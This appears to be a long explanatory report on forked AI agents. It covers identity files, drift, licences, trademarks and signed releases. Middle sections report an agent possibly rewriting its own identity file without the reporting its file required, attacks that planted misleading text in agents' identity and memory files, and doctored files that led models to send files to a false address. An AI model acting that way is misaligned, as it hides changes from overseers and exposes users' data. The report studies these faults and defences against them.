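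In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) compared agents with and without an identity file. They put 13 agents running Claude Opus 4.7 on a simulated island, each alone for 30 hours with no task and a SOUL.md file that described it as curious and easily bored. The agents stacked blocks into towers, drew patterns on the ground, invented sports and tested the island's physics. The researchers then ran five more agents without SOUL.md and with a shorter system prompt, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities.

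Agents on other models did far less, even with the full SOUL.md. Only one of five GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower, and none of five agents on Kimi K2.6 reported laying out a pattern. Each model ran in a different coding harness, which may explain some of the gap. In this setting, the choice of model and harness mattered more than the identity file.

The result is weak evidence about files that push against a model's inclinations, though. The removed file asked for curiosity, and Opus 4.7 was evidently inclined to explore anyway. A file describing a lazy or timid character would have been a harder test. The harness also sent every agent an automatic message to carry on doing whatever it wanted, which encourages activity with or without SOUL.md.

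### When the file drops out

A model acts on an identity file only while the harness keeps supplying it. In *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, Fraile Navarro (2026) investigated an agent called Paul, which ran Claude Opus 4.5 on a customised version of OpenClaw. One day the agent stopped answering as Paul, talked about Paul as someone else, and claimed it couldn't message its user on Discord.

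The harness caused the problem. It put the identity text into the system prompt on the first turn of a session but left it out whenever the session resumed. The model could still see the earlier conversation, including its own replies as Paul. Fraile Navarro had first suspected the scheduled check-ins, which had filled the conversation with automatic exchanges, but repeating them had no effect as long as the identity text was present.

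When Fraile Navarro reproduced this fault, 37 of 40 sessions failed in at least one way. The agent might treat Paul as another person, fail to see that the user was talking to it, or give the standard reply to a check-in. When the harness supplied the text on every turn, none of 20 sessions failed. The agents that lost their character generally fell back on the one from their training, saying "I'm Claude."

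Losing the text didn't always have an immediate effect. None of 20 agents went wrong after a friendly conversation rich in details about Paul, but all ten did after a single automatic check-in. The change could also be hard to notice. In another test, ten agents without the text chatted normally, but all ten identified themselves as Claude when the researcher asked who was speaking.

OpenClaw's developers have since made it reload the text on every turn by default, though operators can still choose the old behaviour. The experiments tested names, not safety rules, but any rule in the missing text would have been lost too, and an operator reading a pleasant chat might not have noticed.

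### What an edited file changes, and what training resists

Tone, length and role are clearly easy to change, at least on some models, and caution may be almost as easy. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) gave GPT-4.1 mini two self-descriptions, one careful and the other brisk and decisive, and asked for advice on five risky matters, such as a suspicious payment. A second model scored the answers. Under the decisive description, the score for favouring immediate action rose from 3 to 6, and the score for acknowledging uncertainty fell from 7 to 4. Neither description was malicious, but an operator deciding whether to release the suspicious payment would have got rasher advice under the decisive one.

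This was a small test on an old model, but it is useful because it involves the kind of edit people make. An operator who is tired of hedging might write "be decisive" without thinking of it as a change to a safeguard.

Training still provides some protection. With the doctored text, Opus 4.6 avoided the harmful action in about four cases out of ten, and Sonnet 4.5 in fewer than one in ten. Training seems least useful when the text misleads the agent about the facts. If the text falsely describes an address as the owner's backup, the model's values give it no reason to refuse to send a file there. Reviewers of a fork's identity files should therefore check new contacts, addresses and claims about the owner's habits, as well as alarming values.

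None of these experiments tested how current models respond to an identity file that openly asks for serious harm, so they can't show how harmful a file must be before models firmly resist it, or whether they ever do. The same SOUL.md may have much more effect on an open-weight model that a forker has retrained.

### Self-editing and drift

Unlike in the earlier cases, it isn't clear who changed the text in Rathbun's case. The operator couldn't say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared. According to a passage quoted in a Hacker News discussion, the operator had connected the agent to Moltbook early on and assumed that "configuration drift" had followed.

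Shambaugh thought it most likely that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added or changed others. The spelling of "Your a scientific programming God!" suggests that the operator wrote that line. If both wrote parts of the file, either the agent ignored the file's instruction to report changes, the operator missed the message, or the operator wrote more of the text than the account suggests.

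A file like this is partly a fork, because a person deliberately changed a copy of the original. The rest may be drift, a buildup of small edits that nobody reviewed, perhaps influenced by what other agents had posted. The distinction matters because you can ask the person who made a fork why a line is there, but there may be no one to ask about drift, even if the two files are identical.

Agents also drift when nobody edits SOUL.md. The 13 island agents started with the same files, model and world, but soon developed different habits. One wrongly recorded that jumping was useless for climbing and told itself not to waste time on it. In 30 hours it never got onto a raised platform, though the other 12 had learned to jump onto them. Another had concluded that it had to throw blocks to stack them, and it built taller towers after the researchers deleted that belief from its memory. On the island,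 these memory notes had a clearer effect on conduct than SOUL.md did.

#### Restoring the old file

Memory also makes drift harder to undo. Tallam let an agent with the decisive self-description build up memories from users who kept rewarding speed and confidence, and then put the careful description back. The score for decisive behaviour had been 2.0 under the careful description and 7.0 after the edit. After the restoration it was 5.4. The share of the change that remained was therefore

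(5.4 − 2.0) ÷ (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68,

or about two thirds.

The experiment did not run the same conversations with an agent that had the careful description, so some of the remaining effect may come from the agent remembering that these users liked quick answers. An operator may want it to remember that. But restoring last month's SOUL.md may not restore last month's conduct, so the operator would also need to look through the memory files.

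Tallam also proposes a rough score for how hard each part of an agent is to oversee:

difficulty = rate of change × influence × (1 − reversibility) ÷ (visibility + 0.05)

Each quantity runs from 0 to 1. Tallam chose the values below for illustration and didn't measure them. An identity file scores only 0.02 because, although it can change constantly, people can easily read it and change it back. Memory scores 0.61, mainly because its effects are harder to see and reverse. These scores help explain why watching SOUL.md alone isn't enough.

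#### Locking and watching the files

One response is to stop the agent from changing its own files. Wang and colleagues instructed agents to be cautious about editing their identity and memory files and to wait for the owner's approval. The share of attacks that got misleading text into the files fell from 87% to 5%. But the agents couldn't reliably tell harmful changes from useful ones, and they blocked legitimate updates almost as often. They made all of these updates without the instruction, but only 0.5% to 13% with it, depending on the model.

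Locking these files may be less of a hindrance in practice than the test suggests. An owner who is there to approve an update could presumably still let it through, so some of the updates the test counted as blocked may only need the owner's approval. The test also combined identity and memory files, which operators need to change at very different rates. Memory is of little use if the agent can't write to it, but few people need their agent's values to change every week. Wilson and colleagues gave none of their agents permission to write to SOUL.md, specifically to prevent the kind of drift reported in the Rathbun case. Locking only that file causes little inconvenience, but it doesn't prevent drift through memory.

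The other response is to let the files change and monitor the changes. *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents*, a paper from June 2026, describes software that turns each edit into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measures how far the edit moves the text towards or away from a particular trait. One agent could use this to check another's updates through a trusted intermediary. The vast majority of edits are harmless, so the hard part is catching the rare bad one without giving people too many warnings.

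This method examines text, but the librarian experiment showed that the same text can produce different conduct on different models. An operator could use the method to decide when to test an agent again, but not to replace the test. A dated history of the identity file, showing who made each edit, would be simpler and would also help. If Rathbun's operator had kept one for SOUL.md, it would have shown whether the operator or the agent added "Don't stand down".

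## What can a licence require of a fork?

A developer who wants to influence what forkers do with an agent can attach a licence to it. A licence permits people to copy and change a work as long as they meet its conditions. Some licences have no conditions, while others require forkers to publish their changes or forbid certain uses. But a licence has force only where the law would otherwise forbid the copying, and the law might not forbid copying some parts of an agent.

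### How a licence binds

Copyright gives authors the exclusive right to copy, change and distribute what they write. An open-source licence lets others do these things on certain conditions. A forker doesn't have to sign the licence, but if they ignore its conditions, they have no permission, so their copy infringes copyright and the author can sue. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) explains that open-source conditions rest on the threat of an infringement suit, not on a claim for breach of contract, and cites *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, a 2008 US appeal over model-railway software.

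The difference between a contract and copyright matters once a copy changes hands. Suppose Ann accepts a developer's terms and passes the agent to Ben. A contract binds only the people who agreed to it, so Ann's agreement doesn't bind Ben. If copyright protects the material, Ben still needs the developer's permission to copy it. If it doesn't, he needs no permission.

Developers can mostly rely on copyright for the harness, because US law treats computer programs as literary works. Copyright protects how a programmer wrote the code but not what the code does. Its protection of the prompts and identity files is less certain.

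### Does copyright protect prompts and identity files?

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Works Not Protected by Copyright* excludes names, including the names of characters, slogans and other short phrases from copyright, however clever they are. OpenClaw's IDENTITY.md, which holds a name, a "vibe" and an emoji, is therefore probably free for anyone to copy. The Office also excludes blank forms, so a template with headings for the user to fill in would get little protection.

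The Office's treatment of recipes is a useful guide to skills and operating rules. In one of its examples, the Office would refuse to register a recipe for Caesar salad dressing with eleven ingredients and three short steps, because simple directions contain too little creative writing. A recipe that creatively explains how or why to do something may qualify, but the copyright covers only the explanation, not the method. By analogy, "confirm destructive actions" is close to a step in the dressing recipe, while a long document that gives reasons for its rules, as Claude's constitution does, is closer to a recipe with a creative explanation.

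A footnote to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Registration Guidance* (2023) accepts that some prompts may be creative enough for copyright. Behr, Nimonaj and colleagues (2025), in *Copyrightability of AI Prompts*, a report for a committee of the International Trademark Association, find that US lawyers generally regard prompts as unprotected because they are short and functional. But they see no reason in principle why a prompt as original as a haiku couldn't qualify. They argue that the Supreme Court has protected the designs on cheerleaders' uniforms, which are useful objects, and that the same reasoning might apply to a useful text. They call this argument a stretch and knew of no US case that had tested it. In the European Union, copyright requires a work to reflect its author's free and creative choices.

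A Shanghai court has denied copyright protection to six short prompts that the plaintiff wrote for the image generator Midjourney. The prompts asked for butterflies, jellyfish and other subjects in an Art Nouveau style, and another account later used identical ones. According to China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026), the court found that the prompts were unordered lists of common artistic terms and amounted to ideas, not protectable expression. It also worried that protecting keywords would restrict everyday language. The plaintiff would have lost anyway, because they had not proved that the defendants controlled the other account. China IP Law Update cautioned that the decision might have limited value as precedent, although City News Service's *Shanghai Court Issues Landmark AI Prompt Copyright Ruling* reports that Shanghai's high court included it in a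 set of typical cases.

OpenClaw's default SOUL.md file is about a page of distinctive prose rather than a list of keywords. The US standard for originality is low, so a US court would probably protect the page as a whole under copyright, but not its shorter lines individually. The protection would be thin, because a forker who restated every boundary in the file in new words would have taken only the ideas, which anyone may use.

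### Text and code that an AI wrote

Much of an agent's text comes from a model, sometimes from the agent itself, and the U.S. Copyright Office registers only human-authored work. Its 2023 guidance compares a prompt to instructions for a commissioned artist. If a user asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, the machine determines the rhymes and words, so the user is not the poem's author. The Office kept this position in its 2025 announcement, *Copyright Office Releases Part 2 of Artificial Intelligence Report*. A prompt alone isn't enough, and copyright covers AI output only where a person determined enough of the expression, for instance by creatively arranging or rewriting it.

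An operator who asks a model for "a SOUL.md for a blunt coding assistant" and uses the answer unchanged probably owns no US copyright in it, and so can't license it to anyone. If the operator rewrites half of the file, copyright covers that half. In the MJ Rathbun case, the operator couldn't say which lines the agent had added, so nobody could say exactly which lines had a copyright owner.

The same rule applies to code. Anyone registering a work with the U.S. Copyright Office must disclose AI-generated material in it and leave that material out of the claim. A developer who tries to enforce a licence on a harness written mostly by a coding agent might find that copyright covers only scattered parts of the code.

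The courts have settled only the case in which a copyright applicant claims no human involvement. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Copyrighting AI and Art* reports that on 2 March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, which left in place a ruling against such an applicant. The harder question is how much a person must contribute when they direct an AI closely. Allen v. Perlmutter, a Colorado case that may help to answer it, was still pending in late May, according to Faegre Drinker's *Can AI Prompting Satisfy the Copyright Office’s Human Authorship Requirement?* (2026).

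### Can a forker escape by having an AI rewrite the code?

Copyright has never stopped people from writing a new program that does the same job as an existing one. To avoid claims of copying, companies used a slow and expensive method called a "clean room", in which one team described what a program did and another, which had never seen the code, wrote a replacement. Sigrid Jin's overnight rewrite of Claude Code's core showed how fast and cheap rewriting has become. In March 2026, a dispute about a much smaller program tested what this means for licences.

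Chardet is a program that works out which character set a piece of text uses. Mark Pilgrim published it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that requires anyone who distributes a changed version to keep it under the same terms. Dan Blanchard, who had maintained it for years, wanted to move it to the much looser MIT licence, partly because the LGPL kept it out of Python's standard library. He had Claude rewrite the whole program and released the result as version 7.0.0 under MIT. *The relicensing of chardet* (Corbet, 2026) sets out the arguments about the change.

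Pilgrim objected that this was not a clean room because Blanchard knew the old code well. He added that using a "fancy code generator" gave Blanchard no extra rights. Blanchard replied that a clean room is only one way to reach an independent result. He had started from an empty repository and told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and a comparison tool found almost no similarity between the versions.

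Low similarity doesn't settle whether a rewrite is derived from the original. Corbet points out that a translation into another programming language would also look different, yet most people would still consider it derived. Chardet itself is an example. Meeker, in *The Chardet Controversy*, notes that Pilgrim's program was a port of a Mozilla library, and Blanchard had earlier explained that chardet was stuck with the LGPL because the code it was based on had that licence. Claude also opened some of the old source during the rewrite, and its training data almost certainly included chardet. Blanchard, in *chardet rewrite controversy*, concedes that Claude "already knows chardet".

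Still, an owner has to show that the new code contains protected expression from the original. In a comment reproduced by Willison (2026), Richard Fontana, a co-author of the current LGPL, saw no basis for requiring version 7.0.0 to stay under the LGPL. As far as he knew, nobody had identified any such expression in the new code. His position seems the stronger one on the evidence so far, although it is a lawyer's opinion and not a ruling. Corbet expected the licence change to stand unless Pilgrim went to court.

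A licence on an agent harness therefore binds people who copy it but may not bind those who ask an AI to build an equivalent. Matching the original's file formats is probably safe too. Henderson and Lemley cite Google v. Oracle, in which the Supreme Court held that copying a programming interface to make compatible software was fair use. ZeroClaw seems to be a similar case, since it reads OpenClaw's identity files but has its own code in another language.

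If an AI wrote the replacement, though, its maker may have no copyright with which to impose a new licence. That might be a problem for a forker who hopes to sell the code or impose strict conditions on later forkers, but not for one who wants to give it away.

### Four kinds of licence

When copyright does apply, a forker's duties depend on the kind of licence.

**Public domain.** Anthropic released Claude's constitution under CC0, a standard document that authors use to give up their copyright as far as the law allows. Forkers can edit or sell the text without naming Anthropic.

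OpenClaw and Grok Build both use permissive licences. OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, which lets people do almost anything with the code as long as copies keep the copyright notice and the licence text. Grok Build uses Apache 2.0, which also requires forkers to mark the files they changed. Neither licence requires forkers to publish their changes. Grok Build's programmers adapted tools from Codex and OpenCode, and met those projects' licence terms largely by including a file of notices, which Willison found in the code.

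Copyleft licences require people who distribute a changed version to release it under the same terms, with its source. Ordinary copyleft licences don't require this of a company that only runs a changed program on its own servers, because it never distributes a copy. The Affero General Public License (AGPL) covers this case by requiring anyone who changes an AGPL program and lets people use it over a network to offer those users the changed source. xAI chose version 3 of the AGPL for its repository of Grok prompts, which people had forked 358 times by late 2025.

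**Behavioural-use licences**, such as the Responsible AI Licences (RAIL), permit copying and changes but forbid listed uses, and forkers must impose the same limits on the next user. The language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion came out under such licences in 2022. Stable Diffusion's licence forbids using the model to harass or defame people, among other things. The best-known RAIL licences cover models, but some cover source code.

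| Licence | Duty when publishing a changed copy | Duty when running a changed copy as an online service |
|---|---|---|
| CC0 | None | None |
| MIT | Keep the notices | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Keep the notices and mark changed files | None |
| AGPL | Release the source under the same licence | Offer users the changed source |
| RAIL | Pass on the use restrictions | Obey the restrictions and bind customers to them |

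#### One fork under each licence

Suppose a small company copies an agent and deletes the instruction in its identity file to keep private matters out of shared spaces. The company runs the fork on its own servers and charges customers $20 a month. Assume for now that copyright protects all the files.

Under CC0, the company has no obligations. The same is true in practice under MIT or Apache 2.0, because their conditions apply to copies that the company hands over, and its customers receive only a service. If it later sold a downloadable version, both licences would require it to include the original notices. Apache 2.0 would also require it to state that it had changed the identity file, but neither would require it to explain what it had removed.

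Under the AGPL, the company may still delete the section and charge for the service, but it must offer its customers the changed files. A customer could compare these files with the original, find the missing lines, and publish the files for everyone else to see. None of the other three kinds of licence would reveal the deletion.

A RAIL licence also allows the deletion itself, because it restricts what people do with the agent, not what its files contain. The company must include those restrictions in its customers' terms. If it then knowingly let the agent harass people, it would break the licence and could lose its right to use the code.

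So none of the four protects the safety section. A developer could add a condition that forkers must keep it, but few people would call the result open source, since open-source licences allow changes of every kind. Forkers also couldn't combine the code with anything under the AGPL, which forbids extra restrictions. A fixed section could even do harm if its wording were faulty, because forkers wouldn't be allowed to correct it.

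The AGPL's advantage shrinks without the assumption about copyright. If the company had an AI rewrite the identity file from scratch and left the harness unchanged, it could argue that it hadn't changed the licensed program. Oddly, xAI put its strictest licence on its prompts, where copyright is most doubtful, and the permissive Apache 2.0 on Grok Build's code, where copyright is stronger.

The AGPL doesn't bind xAI, because a copyright owner needs no permission to use its own work. xAI could therefore keep changing Grok's prompts after it stopped updating the repository. A forker who changed the prompts and used them in a public chatbot would have to offer users the new text.

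The choice of licence also affects whether the original project can use a fork's safety improvements. OpenClaw's maintainers can copy a better permission check from any fork that stays under MIT. If the forker licenses the new code under the AGPL, the maintainers can't include it while keeping the whole project under MIT. MIT also lets a company keep its fork closed, so the original project may never get a useful check that the company adds.

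### The argument over use restrictions

Danish Contractor, Daniel McDuff and colleagues argued for behavioural licences in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (2022). Researchers are under pressure to share code and models, and many organisations have published ethical guidelines for using them, but the guidelines are hard to enforce. A licence could make a guideline a legal condition, so that developers could share their work widely while prohibiting the uses that worry them most, instead of choosing between full release and none.

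The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the most widely used definition of open source, doesn't accept such licences as open source. Its definition forbids discrimination against people, groups or fields of work. Stefano Maffulli, then its director, applied the rule to Meta's Llama 2 in July 2023, objecting that its licence restricted some commercial users and certain purposes.

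This is partly an argument about a label, but there is also a serious practical objection to banning particular uses. A ban on medical advice, such as the one in Stable Diffusion's licence, applies to a careful hospital as well as to a quack. Someone who combines ten components with ten lists of forbidden uses has to obey all ten, and may need a lawyer to tell whether they can. Most of this burden falls on honest users, since fraudsters will ignore the restrictions.

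Henderson and Lemley question whether the restrictions would survive in court. When they wrote, AI companies had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but no model developer had sought damages or a court order. They argue that model weights are probably not copyrightable, because a training process produces them rather than a person. If so, the usual threat of withdrawing copyright permission would fail.

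That leaves contract law. A developer can make each person click to accept the terms before downloading, but people often re-upload models with the terms changed or missing, and the next user has agreed to nothing. Some contract claims may fail even against a person who did click, because US copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims. Partly for this reason, a federal judge in California in 2024 dismissed the social network X's claims against a company that had copied and sold public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on building competing products to fare worst. Bans on impersonation or malicious code are more likely to survive because they aim to prevent harm rather than copying.

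Use restrictions may have a stronger legal basis for agents than for models. Henderson and Lemley consider the software that runs a model the part most likely to have copyright protection. They discount that protection because the software is usually simple and easy to replace, which is less true of a harness with hundreds of thousands of lines. A licence for a human-written harness would therefore grant a real copyright permission, to which a use restriction could attach. However, a determined forker could avoid the restriction by having an AI rewrite the harness cheaply.

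Developers also cannot rely on the US law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works to protect a model's safeguards. Henderson and Lemley report that the U.S. Copyright Office does not consider getting round a model's guardrails, or fine-tuning the model in a way that avoids them, to be the kind of circumvention the law forbids.

Even an enforceable restriction is of little use if nobody can identify the person who broke it. If OpenClaw's licence had banned harassment, MJ Rathbun's operator might have broken it, but the operator was anonymous and Shambaugh, who was harmed, didn't own the copyright. Restrictions are more useful against a company with a name, an address and customers. Such a company may comply without a lawsuit, because its lawyers and investors will read the licence.

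Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to decide which uses are harmful. Private terms can block competitors and discourage honest safety research, and a company can write them to suit itself. Henderson and Lemley are also wary of policymakers who treat the terms as a working safeguard. When a US agency asked in 2024 about the risks of open models, Meta pointed to the uses prohibited by Llama 2's policy. Such prohibitions are a weak safeguard if nobody has ever enforced one.

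### Licences that disappear along the way

A condition can also fail because a later copy omits it. Two studies from 2026 measured this, mainly for models.

*Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) examined 317,133 models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. More than half of the entries for licences and for methods of reuse were empty. The researchers also recorded the sequence of licences along chains of models, each built from the one before. Of 250 distinct sequences, 34.8% contained a step between incompatible licences.

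They then trained software to predict the missing licences from each model's configuration file and tags. This raised the number of traceable chains from 60,965 to 131,356 and the number of distinct sequences to 419, of which 36.8% were incompatible. The similar percentages suggest that the declared licences alone gave a roughly accurate rate. But a predicted licence is only a guess at what the uploader would have declared, and it grants no permissions.

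After the gaps were filled, the most common conflict, at 40.4%, was a commercial model derived from one licensed for non-commercial use. In another 18.7% of conflicts, a different licence replaced a copyleft-style one. In 19.3%, an ordinary licence without use restrictions replaced an AI licence that had them. Anyone who relied on the later licence would not have known about the restrictions.

These figures count distinct sequences, not models. The most common sequence, plain Apache 2.0, accounted for about a third of the chains, so the share of models with a conflict may be well below 36.8%.

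In *Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced licences across 12,180 GitHub projects and the 3,988 models and 708 datasets they depend on. Of these items, 35.4% had no licence. By default, nobody has permission to copy unlicensed work, so these items aren't free to use.

Wang and colleagues found at least one conflict in 52% of the chains, meaning that a later licence was more permissive than an earlier one. This broad definition includes missing licences and MIT projects that depend on Apache 2.0 material, a mixture that programmers use every day with little trouble. The 52% is better read as a measure of untidy records than of likely lawsuits. They reported 60 conflicts to the developers, who had confirmed 11 and fixed eight by the time of writing. Six of the confirmed cases involved AI-specific licences such as Llama 2's, so some real restrictions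 had been lost.

Neither study covers skills or identity files, where the loss of licences could be worse. A project's licence usually sits in a separate file at the top of its repository, so someone who copies only SOUL.md into a private folder unintentionally leaves the licence behind. Developers could reduce this problem by putting a one-line notice in the text file, though the agent would then read it in every session.

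### Names

Trademark law can protect a name, which copyright doesn't. A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that tells customers who is behind a product. Its owner can stop others from using a similar sign in trade if buyers are likely to confuse the two. This right is separate from the licence on the code. Apache 2.0 expressly excludes permission to use the developer's trademarks, except to describe where the code came from, and CC0 doesn't affect trademark rights. A forker may therefore be free to copy an entire agent but still have to rename it.

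In January 2026, for example, when OpenClaw was called Clawdbot, Anthropic objected that "Clawd" was too close to "Claude", and Steinberger renamed the project Moltbot. Clawdbot was not a fork of Anthropic's software, and the objection didn't depend on copied code.

In 2006 Mozilla objected when Debian, a free operating system, shipped a fork of the Firefox browser under the Firefox name. Debian kept its changes but renamed the browser Iceweasel, so users could get either version and tell them apart. Debian used that name for about ten years, until the two projects settled their dispute.

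An agent's developer could use a trademark in the same way, by allowing the name only on forks that keep the permission checks and install security fixes. The company in the earlier example could still delete its safety section and sell the service, but it couldn't advertise the service as OpenClaw. A trademark avoids several weaknesses of a licence, because it applies regardless of whether copyright protects the identity file, who wrote the code, or whether an AI rewrote it. In the chardet dispute, Corbet thought that far fewer people would have objected if Blanchard had released the same code under a new name, "detectchar".

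A trademark would still let the company truthfully advertise "a fork of OpenClaw", and a project that lets everyone use its name for years may find it hard to object later. Forks such as safe-openclaw already include the full name, and a strict policy could force a safer version to rename itself along with the dangerous ones. Trademark law also does little about private use, because an operator who strips an agent's limits and runs it on a spare computer has no customers who could be confused by the name.

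## What does a signed release prove?

A trademark lets OpenClaw's maintainers object when a fork uses their name, but it doesn't help someone who has downloaded a file called OpenClaw tell whether it is genuine. Software developers sign their releases so that anyone can check who approved the files and whether they have changed since. Signing takes little effort and works on a SOUL.md as well as on code, but people can easily mistake a valid signature for a sign of quality.

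### Hashes, signatures and logs

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. The usual method, SHA-256, gives 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that matches a given hash, so a user who has the right hash can check a download without having the original.

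The user still needs a trustworthy source for the hash, because an attacker who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash printed beside it. A signature lets the user detect a replaced hash. The developer signs the hash with a secret private key and publishes the matching public key, which anyone can use to check the signature. Only the private key can produce a valid signature for a given hash.

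An agent consists of many files, so its developer signs a list of them. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has designed a signature format for AI models that works this way. According to the software's package page, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the signed statement contains the path and hash of every file. A single signature covers the whole folder, and the check fails if any file is altered.

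Private keys are a burden to look after. Red Hat's *Who really built that?* points out that a stolen key casts doubt on everything it ever signed, and that most teams avoid the trouble by not signing at all. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the long-lived key with a login. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) describes the steps:

1. The developer, or an automated build job, logs in with an existing identity such as a GitHub account.
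2. Sigstore issues a certificate for that identity that lasts only a short time.
3. The developer's software signs the release.
4. Sigstore adds the signature to a public log.

Because the log is public, developers can search it for signatures made in their name without their knowledge. The log doesn't record which registry a user got the file from, so the same signed file looks identical wherever someone uploads it.

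### Build records

A signature on a finished program doesn't show that the program came from the source code on GitHub. An attacker who controls the build machine can add something that no reader of the source would see. Developers can link the program to its source with a signed build record, also called a provenance statement. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) lists the record's usual contents, including the identity of the build service, the instructions and settings it used, and the hashes of the other software it pulled in.

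SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades these records. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* describes the original four levels, but since version 1.0, released in 2023, SLSA has had three build levels. At Level 1 a record exists. At Level 2 a hosted build service produces and signs it. At Level 3 the service also prevents build jobs from interfering with one another or reaching the signing key. None of the levels grades the code itself, so a harness without permission checks can reach Level 3.

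Outsiders can test a build record by repeating the build. A build is reproducible if the same source, tools and instructions always produce an identical file. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder test, in which the outsider starts with only the published package and has to work out which source and tools produced it. The study covered 34,005 packages from four large registries. Between 53% and 87% of the rebuilds that ran to completion matched the published package, depending on the registry, even though the researchers ignored differences in documentation and packaging details. The main obstacle was finding the exact version of the source.

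A SOUL.md file needs no build, so anyone can check a copy by comparing its hash with the published file's. This verifies only the copy on disk, and an OpenClaw extension can swap in another version before the file reaches the model.

### A fork that changes one line

Suppose Dana publishes the code, system prompt and identity file (SOUL.md) for version 1.0 of an agent called Heron, and signs a list of their hashes. Eli forks Heron and deletes the line "Ask before posting anything in public" from SOUL.md. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

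| File | Hash in Dana's signed list | Hash of Eli's file |
|---|---|---|
| harness.js | 4e07 | 4e07 |
| system-prompt.md | b21c | b21c |
| SOUL.md | 93fa | 0d58 |

If Eli leaves Dana's signature in place, the check fails because SOUL.md no longer matches the list. The user learns that this is not the release Dana signed, but not who changed it or whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake would also make the check fail. Eli can't make the file match by editing the list, because Dana's signature covers the list.

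Eli can instead sign the fork himself. The check then passes for anyone whose software accepts Eli as a signer, and the user learns that Eli approved these files and that nobody has altered them since. Santos-Grueiro (2026) explains in *A Difference Without a Distinction* that if an automated job signs through Sigstore, the certificate also names the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag. A release from Eli's repository therefore carries that repository's name, which helps only if someone reads it. A tool that prints "signature valid" without showing who signed could mislead a user who thinks they are installing Heron.

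A tool could remember the repository in Dana's identity and warn when it changes. This would catch Eli's fork and ignore harmless changes to the branch or tag. Santos-Grueiro found that comparing the full identity set off an alert for 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures, largely because the branch or tag had changed.

Eli's last option is to remove both the signature and the harness's check for it. If the user's installer requires Dana's signature, it will reject the fork. Otherwise the fork will install without a warning. A missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent, because most agent files have never had one.

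None of these checks shows which line is missing. To find it, someone has to compare the two SOUL.md files, and Dana's signature guarantees that one of them is the original. This may be the most useful thing a signed release does for people who review forks, and it works even if forkers sign nothing.

Eli could also leave all three files unchanged and add a fourth that isn't on Dana's list. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* says a strict check should then fail, and recommends strict checking for production releases. But the sample commands in NVIDIA's announcement of its signed skills include an option to ignore unsigned files, so a user who copies them won't be warned about the added file. Or Eli could pass on an old, genuine version of Heron with a known security fault. Dana's signature on it is still valid, so an installer needs to check the version as well.

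### How far agent projects have got

OpenClaw signs every release tag (the label on a particular version of the source) under its *Release policy*, and its publishing workflow rejects any tag without a valid signature. The maintainers never replace a published version, so each fix gets a new version number. These rules cover what the maintainers ship, not the files in an operator's own workspace.

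Skills have weaker protection. Many OpenClaw users get theirs from the project's registry, ClawHub. In July 2026, OpenClaw's *Skills* described a missing signature on a ClawHub skill as "informational" rather than a failure. The user's program relies instead on a verdict from ClawHub's server. ClawHub also gives each skill a card listing its publisher and source, and OpenClaw says the registry verifies these details itself.

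ClawHub users therefore trust the registry rather than the author's key. That is reasonable for people who couldn't judge thousands of unknown keys, but anyone who took over the registry could change both a skill and the verdict on it. Hashes also help only when software checks them. GitLab's *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), an April security advisory, reports that OpenClaw could install plugin archives from ClawHub without enforcing that check.

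NVIDIA has gone further by signing the whole folder of each skill in its own catalogue, using the OpenSSF format, though it calls this a public experiment. Users following its instructions download NVIDIA's certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both, and a first-time user would still see a valid signature.

The OpenSSF format is better established for models. NVIDIA signs every model in its main catalogue, according to its *Model Signature Verification*. Mihai Maruseac, who leads OpenSSF's AI work, said in the July 2026 podcast *Signing the Future* that Kaggle, a site for sharing data and models, signs a model when a user uploads it and then checks the signature. His group plans for the second version of the format to cover skills and files such as AGENTS.md. The library needs little change because it already treats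 a model as a folder of files, which is presumably why NVIDIA could use it for skills without waiting for the second version.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that adoption will be slow unless signing is automatic. Solarin and colleagues found build records on the latest version of only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry. Santos-Grueiro found higher rates in samples of packages that release often, where 43% on npm and 40% on PyPI, the main Python registry, had a build record on at least one release. Since July 2025, npm has attached the record by default when a project publishes through an approved build workflow, according to GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025). Skill registries are further behind, and *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a Sigstore-like system for them as future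 work in March.

### What a valid signature leaves open

NVIDIA says signing proves only that a skill is the one that was signed, not that it is safe. *After the Party* (2026), a study of ClawHub, similarly notes that signed build records certify something narrow, not safety or observed behaviour. For example, MJ Rathbun's operator could have signed the SOUL.md that said "Don't stand down", and it would have passed every check.

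Software, like people, can put too much trust in a signature. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) criticizes most harnesses for treating a signature plus clearance as trust. It proposes that a harness ask a person for approval before every irreversible action by an unverified skill. For a verified skill, the harness would ask only when the skill goes beyond its verified list of abilities.

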